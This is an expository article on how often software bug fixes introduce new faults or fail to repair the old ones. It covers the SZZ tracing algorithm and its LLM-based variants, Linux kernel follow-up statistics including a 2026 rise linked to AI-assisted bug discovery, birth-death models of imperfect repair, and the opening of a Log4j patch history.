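In *Geriatric Issues of Aging Software*, the consultant Capers Jones reported that roughly 7% of repairs across the software industry contain a new defect, and that the rate exceeds 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications. Jones compiled his figures largely from companies he had advised, so outsiders cannot check them as they can a public bug database. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a much higher rate from an informal setting. Of 100 fixes for neural-network code posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 29 introduced at least one new bug.

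| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes for post-release faults that affected users | At least 14.8–24.4% of fixes |
| Park and colleagues | Bugs with more than one change | 22.5–32.8% of bugs |
| An and colleagues | Bugs with more than one change | 10.3–26.9% of bugs |
| An and colleagues | Reopened reports, for any reason | 5.3–13.7% of bugs |
| Gu and colleagues | Reports reopened because of a faulty fix | About 3–5% of bugs |
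| Jones | Repairs that contain a new defect | About 7% of repairs |
| *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* | Posted fixes that introduce a new bug | 29% of fixes |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of software and faults. Operating systems contain a lot of concurrent code, which is especially hard to fix, and a Stack Overflow answer usually gets no formal review or regression testing. The size of the change also matters. Zeller's *Learning from Mistakes* cites a 2004 study in which only 4% of one-line changes introduced an error. The denominators differ too. Gu and colleagues divided by all reported bugs, including those nobody fixed, so their percentage is lower than a share of fixes would be.

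Jones and the Stack Overflow study count only new faults. Yin and colleagues also count fixes that left part of the original problem in place, as do the studies of supplementary patches and reopened reports. Including incomplete fixes could bring Jones's 7% close to the lower end of Yin's range, if they were about as common as new defects.

Later studies of the Linux kernel have addressed narrower questions, so it is hard to tell whether the 2011 rates still hold. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) covers only security fixes that left part of the problem unfixed. Beale's ratio of about 0.08 covers all kinds of fixes but counts only the follow-ups that developers tagged. It may be lower than Yin's figures because developers got better at fixing bugs, because the broader sample includes easier faults, or because some follow-ups were not tagged.

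Finally, a faulty fix goes uncounted if the data end before anyone corrects it. An and colleagues' Mozilla data run from March 2007 to August 2010, so a fix from July 2010 had about a month for a follow-up to appear. The second change to Mozilla's build system came 378 days after the first. If the first had come in roughly the last 30% of the period, the data would have shown only one attempt to fix the bug. Even with a longer period, researchers would miss a regression reported under a new bug number unless they traced it back to the fix that introduced it.

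## The SZZ algorithm: tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Tracing a regression back to a faulty fix means finding the *bug-introducing change*, the earlier code change that created the fault, and checking whether that change was itself a fix. Doing this by hand is slow and uncertain. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues tried it on the cloud software Nova and the search engine Elasticsearch. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting data include a usable bug-introducing change for only 71 of 116 bugs. A study of tens of thousands of bugs needs a program to do the tracing.

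Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller described the method now called SZZ, after their initials, in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). They ran it on the histories of Eclipse (78,954 submissions by developers) and Mozilla (109,658) up to January 2005. Counting each change to a single file separately, they found that 23.7% of the Eclipse changes that belonged to a fix led to a later fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%.

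These percentages are not re-fix ratios, because one fix can change several files and SZZ can trace one later fix to several earlier changes. Still, Mozilla's 45% is well above the ratio of 0.34 estimated from the number of changes per bug. SZZ could be finding regressions that the other method misses or picking the wrong changes.

### How the algorithm works

1. Link each bug report to its fix. The program looks for bug numbers in the messages that developers write to accompany their changes. It then checks each match against the bug report, for instance by asking whether developers resolved the bug as fixed and whether the person assigned to it made the change. Two such signs are enough, or one if the message also looks like a bug fix.
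2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Find the last change to each of those lines before the fix. Version-control systems, which store a project's history, have a command for this. In Git it is called *blame*.
4. Discard any change that came after the bug report, because it can't have caused a failure that someone had already seen. The original method makes an exception if the later change was itself a fix, since it may have been an incomplete fix for the same bug.

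Suppose Ana writes a function that averages a film's ratings. It crashes when a film has no ratings, because it divides by zero. Ben fixes this, as bug 17, by adding 1 to the number of ratings. The blame command then shows:

```
1  Ana    3 March   def average(ratings):
2  Ana    3 March       total = 0
3  Ana    3 March       for r in ratings:
4  Ana    3 March           total = total + r
5  Ben    9 May         return total / (len(ratings) + 1)
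```

Ben's change stopped the crash, but three ratings of 4 now average 3. A user reports this on 1 June as bug 30, and Dana fixes it by changing line 5 to divide by `max(len(ratings), 1)`. SZZ traces the previous change to that line back to Ben and keeps his change because it came before the report. The result is correct and shows that Ben's fix caused a regression. A count by bug number would have shown two unrelated bugs, each fixed once.

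Now suppose that Carla had renamed a variable on 20 May:

```
1  Ana    3 March   def average(ratings):
2  Carla  20 May        points = 0
3  Ana    3 March       for r in ratings:
4  Carla  20 May            points = points + r
5  Carla  20 May        return points / (len(ratings) + 1)
```

Dana makes the same repair, but SZZ now picks Carla's harmless change and misses Ben's faulty fix. The date check doesn't help, because Carla also made her change before the bug was reported. If she had renamed the variable as part of a correct fix for another bug, SZZ would have counted that fix as faulty.

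### Where it goes wrong

A fix that only adds lines, such as a forgotten check, gives SZZ no existing lines to trace. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that 17.5% of fixes in the Linux kernel only added lines, compared with a median of 7.6% in an earlier study of Apache projects. These fixes made up over 40% of the kernel fixes for which basic SZZ found no correct change. A variant called A-SZZ traces the lines of code around the addition, on the assumption that whoever wrote them left out the check.

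Cosmetic edits cause the opposite problem, because even moving a bracket counts as the latest change to that line. AG-SZZ ignores changes to formatting and comments, and MA-SZZ also skips merges and other version-control housekeeping. Carla's renaming is a refactoring, a change that restructures code without changing what it does. RA-SZZ uses a separate tool to detect refactorings and ignores them, but it works only on Java.

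Developers also combine bug fixes with unrelated edits in one change. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) cites a manual check in which about 64% of the file changes submitted with bug fixes were not part of the fix, and many of these were changes to tests. Each unrelated edit can add a wrong candidate for the change that introduced the bug. L-SZZ and R-SZZ limit these errors by keeping only one candidate for each fix. L-SZZ keeps the largest change, and R-SZZ keeps the most recent. Herbold and colleagues' version ignores edits to tests, examples and tutorials.

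Some reports labelled as bugs describe something else, mostly requests for improvements and the like. In 38 Apache projects, Herbold and colleagues found 74 of these mislabelled reports for every 100 that described a bug. SZZ can also link a change to the wrong report. A core developer of Nutch, a web crawler, once filed a test report that received the number 1, so basic SZZ could treat any of that developer's changes as a bug fix if its message contained a 1. Because of both problems, only about half of the changes that SZZ identified as fixes were fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Herbold and colleagues corrected the labels by having two people read every report.

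Other faults come from outside the code, for example from a library the program uses or a change in what users require. These accounted for 17 of the 116 bugs in the Nova and Elasticsearch data. No change in the project's history introduced them, but SZZ will still label one as bug-introducing if the fix changed any existing lines. Researchers have to remove these bugs from the data by hand.

The cause can also be in a different part of the same program. In more than 13% of the kernel cases, the fix and the bug-introducing change had no file in common. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to convert the units in one of them, and the later fix touched only that file. In other cases, the cause is further back in the history of the right line. Lyu and colleagues' variant, TC-SZZ, follows each line back to its origin and returns every change along the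 way. It found the cause of 17.7% of the failures that missing lines did not explain, but it also returned many more wrong candidates.

Real histories combine these problems, so it is hard to tell why a tool fails. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides artificial histories for 279 scenarios with known answers, grouped into 17 categories.

### Tests against developers' own records

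Researchers judge SZZ by its *precision*, the share of the changes it picks that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of the true bug-introducing changes it finds. On the Nova and Elasticsearch bugs, the Rodríguez-Pérez team found a recall of about 70% but a precision of only 24%. They accepted only the first change that helped introduce a bug, so some picks they counted as wrong may be later changes that also contributed to it.

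Researchers can misjudge code they did not write, so Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched 19.6 million changes for messages in which developers said which earlier change had introduced the bug. They confirmed 1,930 such fixes by hand and tested SZZ on 1,115 of them. Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 Linux kernel fixes with "Fixes:" tags, in which developers name the change that each fix repairs. In 81% of the 383 fixes they checked, the tag clearly pointed to the cause. Some of SZZ's apparent errors on the kernel may therefore be errors in the tags.

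Newer variants use language models. LLM4SZZ (2025) has a model choose which statements to trace and then judge the candidate commits. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model tools for searching further when blame does not find the cause. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), Risse and Böhme first built SZZ-Agent, which can run a binary search over a file's history. They then got better results from a simpler agent that turns the fix into short search terms, looks for them in earlier changes to the same files, and reads the matches.

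Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, compared these methods on 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' collection, after removing clues to the answer from the developers' messages. They also gave the same task to Claude Code, a coding agent, without telling it how to search. It usually read the list of earlier changes and then inspected the promising ones. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. Every method that used a language model used Claude Sonnet 5.

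| Method | 1,115 fixes, many projects | 76,046 Linux fixes | 79 Java fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 39% / 69% | 42% / 58% | 28% / 66% |
| AG-SZZ | 45% / 60% | 42% / 56% | 26% / 60% |
| MA-SZZ | 36% / 64% | 40% / 55% | 24% / 57% |
| L-SZZ | 52% / 45% | 57% / 43% | 48% / 42% |
| R-SZZ | 66% / 57% | 59% / 45% | 54% / 47% |
| LLM4SZZ | – | – | 62% / 59% |
| AgentSZZ | – | – | 74% / 64% |
| SZZ-Agent | – | – | 66% / 62% |
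| Simple-SZZ-Agent | – | – | 70% / 70% |
| Claude Code | – | – | 77% / 78% |

(Each cell gives precision, then recall.)

Among the older methods, R-SZZ has the best balance on all three sets. Its rule is crude, but most bugs have only one bug-introducing change, so a method that picks several for each fix will often be wrong. On the 129 fixes with real bug reports, the date check raised R-SZZ's precision only from 64% to 67%. RA-SZZ handles only Java, and on the 79 Java fixes its precision (25%) and recall (49%) were both lower than basic SZZ's.

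Claude Code disagreed with the developers' records at least once in 22 of the 79 cases. Kondo and colleagues examined all 22 and found the agent wrong in six, the record wrong in seven, and the other nine ambiguous. In four of the ambiguous cases, one change had created a fault that stayed harmless until a later change altered how the program used the code, and either change could count as the cause. After corrections and exclusions, 67 cases remained, on which Claude Code's precision and recall were both about 94%. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers looked hardest for errors in the records that the agent had disagreed with. But Simple-SZZ-Agent also improved, to 83%, and remained second. Claude Code cost about 17 cents per fix, so tracing all 76,046 kernel fixes would cost around $12,600.

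### Which way the errors push

Low recall lowers the estimated share of faulty fixes and low precision raises it, so whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on the SZZ variant. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fixes caused a later fault, and that SZZ's wrong picks are as likely to be fixes as its correct ones. At the precision and recall that Rosa and colleagues measured, basic SZZ would flag about 177 fixes, 69 of them correctly, and R-SZZ would flag about 86, 57 of them correctly. The estimated share of faulty fixes would be 17.7% with basic SZZ and 8.6% with R-SZZ, compared with a true share of 10%.

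Wrong picks probably fall on fixes more often than that. SZZ picks the latest change to a line, and in troublesome code that change is often a fix. In the original method, the exception in step 4 adds to this bias. If someone changes a line after the bug report and a later fix changes it again, SZZ discards the first change if it was ordinary work but keeps it if it was a fix. This lets SZZ find incomplete fixes, but it also counts fixes that developers deliberately split into stages. Mislabelled reports can also raise the estimate, because SZZ treats a later improvement to sound code as a sign that the code was faulty. Estimates from basic SZZ are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, while with R-SZZ the error could go either way.

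This makes some published conclusions more reliable than others. In Mozilla, fixes were only slightly more likely than other changes to lead to a later fix, and these biases could easily explain the gap. In Eclipse, they were almost three times as likely, so fixes probably were riskier there, though perhaps not by that much. Also in Eclipse, 12.2% of Friday's changes and 12.1% of Thursday's led to a later fix. That difference is far too small to trust, although Śliwerski and colleagues reported Friday as the riskiest day for changes and subtitled their paper "(On Fridays.)".

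Their finding that changes which led to fixes were about three times as large as other changes has better support. Beale used developers' tags instead of SZZ and also found that large kernel fixes need more follow-ups. The size of the effect is still doubtful, because later fixes are more likely to touch lines from a large change, which gives SZZ more chances to wrongly identify it as the source of a bug.

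SZZ is especially likely to mislead studies of refactoring, because refactoring rewrites many lines that already contain faults. In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues estimated that about 15% of refactorings in three Java projects led to a bug fix. They counted a refactoring if SZZ picked any change to the same class, a unit of Java code, between the same two releases, so the refactoring itself may not have caused the bug. These errors mostly exaggerate the harm, so their conclusion that most refactorings do no harm still holds. Their finding that moving code between related classes is especially risky is less certain. They warn that "inducing" a fix, in SZZ's sense, does not necessarily mean causing it.

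SZZ is used most in defect prediction, which trains a program to recognise risky code from past examples. Eight of the 15 public data sets available in August 2019 relied on basic SZZ, according to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022). Herbold and colleagues found that mislabelled training examples did not significantly harm the predictions, but mislabelled test examples could significantly change the scores. The predictors may therefore work even where their published accuracy is unreliable.

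Xiao and colleagues also used SZZ in their study of regression chains in Linux, which found that bugs in chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. They used it only where the bug reports didn't identify the bug-introducing change. Wherever SZZ identified the wrong change, it could have broken a real chain or created a false one, so the number of chains is less certain than the existence of those that developers documented themselves, such as the one in the Intel graphics driver.

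## The Linux kernel: how many further fixes each fix needs

Since version 2.6.12, Linux developers have recorded every change to the kernel in Git with a message explaining it, so researchers can follow a fix for years and count the further fixes it needed.

Xiao and colleagues started with 1,579 regressions from bug reports on 57 versions of the kernel, from 2.6.12 to 4.9, and looked for the *commits*, or recorded changes, that had introduced and fixed each one. They found 1,542 commits that fixed a regression and 1,148 that introduced one. Sixty commits did both, so about 3.9% of the fixes caused another regression in the collection.

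Those 60 commits produced 100 chains like the one in the Intel graphics driver. The chains overlap, because a fix that causes two regressions belongs to at least two chains. The 100 chains contain only 133 different regressions, and 24 of the chains pass through one group of 14 linked regressions in the code for ACPI, a standard for managing power and hardware. The number of commits is therefore a better measure of how often fixes went wrong than the number of chains.

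Nearly all the chains were short. Ninety-five contained two regressions, and five, including the Intel chain, contained three. In version 2.6.24, each regression in a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one, so a chain of two took nearly five times as long as an isolated regression. Chains accounted for 43.6% of the total fix time for that version's regressions. These times run from the report of a bug to its closure, so they include waiting. In 71% of chains, the first regression took the longest. Some faults are probably hard to fix, so their fixes take longer and are more likely to be faulty.

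Device drivers and processor-specific code accounted for 92.4% of the repairs. Nobody owns all the hardware this code supports, so a fix that works on the developer's machine can fail on someone else's. In 13 of the chains, the last regression appeared at least four major versions after the first.

The 3.9% figure is a minimum. A faulty fix counts only if the fault it repaired was itself a reported regression. Woodhouse's 2009 change, which started the Intel chain, was a fix for a firmware problem that was not a regression, so it counts only as a cause. Incomplete fixes do not form chains either, because two attempts at the same bug involve only one bug. For 451 of the 1,579 regressions, Xiao and colleagues lacked either the commit that introduced the fault or the one that fixed it, so they could not detect any chain that depended on the missing commit.

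### Counting follow-ups by tag

Beale uses the kernel's "Fixes:" tags to cover all kinds of fixes. If Gardner had used one in July 2010, it would have read "Fixes: f1befe71", followed by the title of Wilson's patch. Anyone could then have found the follow-up by searching for tags that named Wilson's fix.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyzed the kernel history under Beale's direction. The history has about 1.5 million commits, of which 146,703 carry a tag that names another commit in it. To measure the re-fix ratio at two years, Beale counts the follow-ups written within two years of each fix. He leaves out fixes less than two years old, since they could look good only because people haven't had time to find their faults.

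For fixes made from 2018 to 2023, the ratio depends on how long one waits:

| Time since the fix | Follow-ups per fix |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.024 |
| 90 days | 0.041 |
| 180 days | 0.052 |
| 1 year | 0.064 |
| 2 years | 0.076 |
| 3 years | 0.084 |

Follow-ups accumulate with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the period adds roughly 0.011 follow-ups per fix. The second year adds about as many as the six months before it, and the third and fourth years together add about as many again. A fix is most likely to need repair soon after its release, but the risk never reaches zero. The total could in theory grow without limit, though at this rate it would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach one follow-up per fix.

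Larger fixes need more follow-ups, but not in proportion to their size:

| Lines changed | Fixes | Follow-ups per fix within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 28,535 | 0.023 |
| 6–10 | 18,225 | 0.057 |
| 21–40 | 9,962 | 0.138 |
| 81–160 | 1,939 | 0.351 |
| 321–1,000 | 122 | 0.631 |

Beale fits these figures with the formula

N(s) = 0.004 + 0.013·s^0.7,

where s is the number of lines changed. Doubling the size of a fix multiplies the expected follow-ups by about 1.6, and a tenfold increase multiplies them by about five. For the largest fixes the formula predicts 0.95 follow-ups, well above the 0.63 observed, so it should not be stretched beyond a few hundred lines.

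The formula predicts that splitting one large fix into ten equal patches would double the total number of follow-up fixes, because each patch would need a fifth as many as the large fix. Beale treats this as a prediction to test. He estimated the formula from commits whose size developers had chosen for their own reasons, and reviewers may examine ten small patches more closely than one large one.

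Ordinary commits, meaning those without a "Fixes:" tag, need 0.124 follow-ups each within two years, compared with 0.077 for fixes from the same period. Ordinary commits need more because they are larger, with a median of 15 changed lines compared with six for fixes. Among commits of equal size and age, fixes need about 1.14 times as many follow-ups as ordinary commits. This gives some support to the belief that repairing code is riskier than writing it, but the difference is small.

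The ratio was also steady from 2018 to 2023. Depending on the year, each fix needed an average of 0.049 to 0.055 follow-ups within 180 days and 0.071 to 0.079 within two years. The ratio had risen by about 70% between 2015 and 2018, probably because more developers had started to use the tag. Brooks expected the ratio to rise as a system ages, but there is no sign of that over these six years. By this measure, developers did not get better at fixing bugs during that time either.

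Beale does not sort the follow-ups into incomplete fixes and regressions. A large fix might need more follow-ups because it misses more cases of the original fault or because it breaks more code that used to work, and counting tags can't distinguish these causes. He suggests classifying a few hundred follow-ups by hand.

### The jump in 2026

From 2019 to 2025, fixes of any given age needed follow-ups at about the same rate every year. For fixes between one and three years old, that rate was about 10 follow-ups a year per 1,000 fixes, but from May to September 2026 it was 31. For fixes between five and eleven years old, the rate rose from 2 to 6.9.

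The same thing happened to ordinary code. Beale's "fix rate multiplier" is the number of fixes that all code more than 180 days old received in a quarter, divided by the number expected for its age at earlier rates. It rose from 1.2 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.5, then 2.5, and finally 3.9 in July to September 2026. For earlier fixes alone, the last figure was 3.5, within the margin of error of the 3.9 for ordinary commits.

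Part of the rise came from developers using the "Fixes:" tag more consistently. Among fixes marked for copying into older, stable versions of the kernel, the share with the tag rose from 81% in the year to September 2025 to 93% a year later. After adjusting for this and using only the year to September 2025 as the baseline, Beale puts the multiplier at about 3.0, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 3.4. The number of fixes marked for copying, tagged or not, grew 3.4-fold over the same period, so better tagging does not explain the whole rise.

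People were finding faults that had been in the kernel for years. The old code had not become worse, since a commit from 2017 has the same contents today, although a later change nearby can make a harmless flaw in it harmful. The effect was strongest in the oldest code, where the uncorrected multiplier reached 4 to 6 for ordinary commits between five and ten years old, compared with 2.5 to 3 for those between one and four.

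Many of the faults were also potential security problems. The share of fixes to older code that received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, rose from 22% to 38%. The kernel project assigns a CVE to any fix with a plausible effect on security, so an entry does not mean that an attacker could exploit the fault. The increase was larger in the core of the kernel, which developers test and review most heavily, than in the drivers where Xiao and colleagues found most of their chains.

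The steady ratio of 0.08 in earlier years was therefore the number of faults per fix that people found within two years using the methods they had, not the total number in an average fix. By 2026 they evidently had better methods.

### The evidence that AI caused it

The rise began at about the time kernel developers adopted rules for AI coding assistants. They wrote the rules on 23 December 2025 and merged them on 6 January 2026. Contributors who used AI were to add an "Assisted-by:" line naming the tool. In the last quarter of 2025, contributors declared AI use in only six fixes to older code. In July to September 2026, they declared it in 2,457, which is 30% of the total and equal to 42% of the increase.

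The true share is probably higher. The maintainers dropped the tag on 13 October 2026 after concluding it was no longer a reliable signal. According to the commit that removed it, about 10% of all commits in the latest development cycle carried the tag, "while actual LLM use is far more widespread".

New contributors provide more evidence. Fixes to older code by people who had never contributed to the kernel before rose from 258 a quarter to 3,149. Of the 30 people, groups and automated systems that developers most often credited with reporting bugs between April and September 2026, 25 had received no credit in the previous year. Few people used to have the expertise to find a ten-year-old fault in the kernel, and a tool that supplies some of that expertise would bring in newcomers like these.

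Beale calls this strong circumstantial evidence. The main gap is that an "Assisted-by:" line doesn't show whether the AI found the fault or only wrote the patch for one that a person had found. Without the fixes declared as AI-assisted, the uncorrected multiplier is still about 2.7, and undeclared fixes by established developers also rose by 40%. Some of that may be undeclared AI use, and some may be people looking harder because others were finding so much. But first-time contributors were producing twelve times as many fixes to older code within nine months, and AI-assisted discovery is a much more likely cause of that than a surge of ordinary human interest.

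### Fewer quick repairs to new fixes

New fixes were getting fewer follow-ups while old ones were getting more. Vulnerability fixes made in 2025 needed an average of 0.044 follow-ups each within 90 days, and those made from May to August 2026 needed 0.025. For other tagged fixes, the average fell from 0.039 to 0.022. The fall also appears in the first 30 days after fixes that had been out for four to six months, so it is not caused by follow-ups still waiting to enter the kernel.

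The number of follow-ups written within 30 days hardly changed. There were about 29 a month in 2025 and between 24 and 37 a month from May to September 2026, while the number of fixes doubled and then tripled. Beale offers three explanations:

- **Delayed detection.** People have turned their attention to old code and will find the faults in new fixes later.
- **Better or easier fixes.** AI may have improved the patches, or old faults may be more isolated and so safer to repair.
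- **A change in the records.** Different people are writing fixes, or developers are tagging follow-ups less reliably.

It seems unlikely that tagging became less reliable, since developers tagged a larger share of their fixes in 2026 than before. Delayed detection fits the other data well. Fixes to code under 180 days old stayed at 400 to 600 a month, while fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 to about 1,400. The share of fixes to older code that included a line recording that someone had tested them fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. This drop is hard to reconcile with patches being more careful, though it is compatible with their being easier.

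Later counts should distinguish between these explanations. If people are just taking longer to find the faults, the number of follow-ups to fixes from mid-2026 will reach the usual level within a year or two. If the fixes are better or easier, the number will stay low. The 180-day figures for June and July 2026 will be complete by the end of January 2027.

### Models of imperfect repair

Engineers were modelling failed repairs before Brooks wrote about OS/360. In 1964 P. A. W. Lewis, a statistician at IBM, studied three records of computer breakdowns, with 109, 186 and 255 failures. The breakdowns came in clusters, although the standard theory, which treated a computer as a large collection of parts that fail independently, predicted that they would occur at random. As Lewis and Shedler (1977) explain in *Analysis and Modelling of Point Processes in Computer Systems*, technicians did not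 always find the faulty part at the first attempt, and the machine soon failed again.

In Lewis's model, original failures arrive at random, and each repair has a fixed chance of working. When a repair doesn't work, the failure recurs after a while. If each attempt fails with probability q, an original failure needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, the same formula as for the re-fix ratio. Fitting the model to the three records showed that the machines' failure rates differed because some were maintained better than others. A burst of breakdowns did not necessarily mean that a machine was wearing out.

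This model covers only incomplete fixes, which leave the old failure in place but never cause a new one, so repairing always ends as long as each attempt has some chance of success. Kremer's *Birth-Death and Bug Counting* (1983) added regressions by using the *birth-death process*, a model of populations. It treats the faults in a program as the population, a successful repair as a death, and a repair that introduces a fault as a birth.

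Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006) use the same idea in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*. Each repair has three possible outcomes:

1. With probability p, the program has one fault fewer.
2. With probability q, the number of faults stays the same.
3. With probability r, the program has one fault more.

The expected change in the number of faults per repair is r − p, so the number tends to fall if p is larger than r and to grow if r is larger than p. The second outcome leaves one further fix to make and the third leaves two, so R = q + 2r. Since p + q + r = 1, 1 − R = p − r, so the condition R < 1 is equivalent to p > r. With p = 0.8, q = 0.12 and r = 0.08, R is 0.28 and each fault takes about 1.4 repairs.

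Even when the birth rate exceeds the death rate, a population may die out by chance. Lecture notes by Geritz, a mathematician at the University of Helsinki, give the probability of this as the ratio of the death rate to the birth rate, raised to the power of the starting population. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.4, a program with one fault has a 75% chance of ending up with none, but a program with ten has only about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰).

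### How far the kernel is from a runaway

A fix can need any number of follow-up fixes in Beale's branching process, but at most two in Kremer's model. The question is how much faster discovery would have to become before fixes needed an average of one follow-up each.

At the rates before 2026, a fix attracted about 0.05 follow-ups in its first 180 days and another 0.04 by the end of its fifth year. The multiplier, M, applies only to code more than 180 days old, so the five-year ratio is

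R = 0.05 + 0.04M.

This gives 0.09 at M = 1 and 0.17 at M = 3, the corrected level of 2026. It reaches 1 when M is 0.95/0.04, or about 24. Over ten years, more follow-ups have time to appear, so the threshold is nearer 20. Beale therefore puts the threshold at 20 to 25. Discovery would have to stay that fast for years, since most of the extra follow-ups appear long after the fix.

The amount of work rises much sooner, because faster discovery also uncovers faults in ordinary code. Before 2026, about 63% of fixes to ordinary code were for code more than 180 days old. As an example, assume that there are 100 newly found faults at the old rate and that M rises to 3.

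1. The 63 faults in older code become 189. The 37 in newer code stay at 37, which makes 226 in all.
2. At the old ratio of 0.09, each fault needed 1/(1 − 0.09), or 1.10 fixes. At 0.17 it needs 1.20.
3. The total rises from about 110 fixes to about 272, so there is 2.5 times as much work.

Most of this comes from new discoveries. They alone would multiply the work by 2.26, and the higher re-fix ratio adds about a tenth to that. The balance shifts as M grows:

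| Multiplier | Newly found faults | Five-year R | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.33 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 9.2 | 0.61 | 21 |

(Newly found faults and total work are multiples of their level before 2026.)

At M = 14, every chain of fixes would still end, but developers would have 21 times as much work. They would get into difficulty long before that, because waits grow faster than workload. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. For a team that is busy 30% of the time, this expression equals 0.43. If the team's work grows 2.5-fold, it is busy 75% of the time and the expression equals 3, so the average wait is seven times as long. A team that was busy 40% of the time would now be busy all the time, and its queue would grow without limit at a re-fix ratio of only 0.17.

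Nobody has measured how busy kernel developers are, so these are only illustrations. Capacity can also grow. Between April and September 2026, 51% more people reviewed fixes to older code than in the same months of 2025, and each reviewed 71% more of them. The median time from writing a fix to its acceptance was 5.2 days from May to October 2026, barely longer than 4.8 days in 2025. This excludes the time a bug report waits for someone to write a fix, where a queue might form first.

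Even with a low re-fix ratio, then, the work may never run out. Each fault eventually stops producing more work, but new faults may turn up faster than people can fix them. The team in Belady and Lehman's model is overwhelmed in the same way, although its new errors come from the system's size rather than from better searching.

### Where the model could be wrong

The model assumes that a follow-up is no riskier than any other fix. Beale checked whether size makes a difference and found that a fix a hundred times larger than another has follow-ups only about twice as large. Allowing for this adds less than a tenth to the ratio. But follow-ups may be riskier for other reasons, for example because the fault is hard to understand, and in Mozilla the chance of needing another change rose with each attempt. Suppose first fixes have a ratio of 0.08 and all later ones have 0.4. The expected number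 of fixes per fault is then 1 + 0.08/(1 − 0.4), or 1.13, compared with 1.09 if every fix has a ratio of 0.08. A few faults would need much longer chains of fixes, but the total number of fixes would hardly change.

Xiao and colleagues' data show no clear sign that the risk of another regression rises as a chain of fixes gets longer. Five of their 100 chains (5%) went on to a third regression, close to the 3.9% of all fixes that caused one. This is weak evidence, because there are few long chains and many of them overlap.

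The calculations assume that the ratio M is constant, but it rose throughout 2026. *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (Kendall, 1948) showed that birth-death models can handle changing rates if we know how they will change. Beale fitted three curves to the nine months of weekly counts for 2026, and all three fit equally well. By the end of 2027, M would reach about 25 if it grew exponentially at a steady rate, 8 if it grew linearly, and 5 if it levelled off. An M of 25 would be past the threshold for a runaway if it lasted, while an M of 5 would mean about four times the old workload.

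The ratio for new fixes is also uncertain. The model still assumes 0.05 follow-ups per fix in the first 180 days, even though early follow-ups nearly halved in 2026. If the missing follow-ups never appear, the five-year ratio at M = 3 would be about 0.15 instead of 0.17.

The formula's most important assumption is that every fix contains an unlimited number of faults. It multiplies the old discovery rate by M indefinitely, but a fault found today can't be found again next year. Suppose the average fix contains 0.15 faults, of which people used to find 0.09 in five years. However fast the search became, the ratio couldn't exceed 0.15, so even the 0.17 that Beale gives for the present level would be impossible. Much of the extra work in 2026 would then be work that developers would have had to do later anyway.

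For the ratio to reach 1, the average fix would have to contain at least one fault. The average tagged fix changes about 14 lines, and one fault per 14 lines seems very high for code that other developers have reviewed. Better tools can find more of the faults, but they can't raise the ratio above the number of faults in the average fix. A runaway through discovery alone therefore looks unlikely, although a long overload is still plausible.

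It is unknown how close the kernel is to running out of faults to fix. The new methods increased fixes to commits from eight to ten years ago at least as strongly as fixes to recent ones, so earlier searches had missed many faults. Fixes have not yet peaked and then declined for any group of commits. A decline in fixes to old code could mean that few faults remain or that developers have no time to fix more, and the kernel's history records only completed fixes, not the reports still waiting.

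## Log4j and other security patches that left or opened holes

Kernel fixes that received a CVE needed an average of 0.089 follow-ups within two years, only slightly more than the 0.077 for tagged fixes in general. But a faulty security fix can do more harm than other faulty fixes, because an attacker can choose the inputs. A fix that handles 99% of the inputs that trigger a fault prevents about 99% of accidental failures, but it may not prevent any attacks.

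### Log4j, December 2021

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs. Many organisations run it inside other software without knowing. It replaces placeholders in text, called *lookups*, with values such as a user's name. One type of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which can fetch objects from other computers. Log4j also carried out any lookups in the messages it logged, which often contain text that strangers have typed. An outsider could therefore make a server fetch and run a program.

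Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, according to TechTarget. Apache gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Apache's security page records what each of the next four releases changed.

Apache published the flaw on 10 December, with Log4j 2.15.0 as the fix. This version switched off lookups in messages by default and limited JNDI connections to the same computer. But some programs used a lookup in Log4j's configuration file to add outside data, such as a login name, to each log entry, and Log4j still carried out any lookups hidden in that data. Attackers could also get around the limit on connections.

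Apache disclosed a second Log4j flaw on 14 December, four days after the first. It initially described the flaw as a way to crash a program and gave it a severity score of 3.7, but raised the score to 9.0 after researchers found ways to use the flaw to run code. Version 2.16.0 removed lookups in messages completely and turned JNDI off by default. Lookups in the configuration file still worked, and an attacker could crash the program by supplying one that referred to itself.

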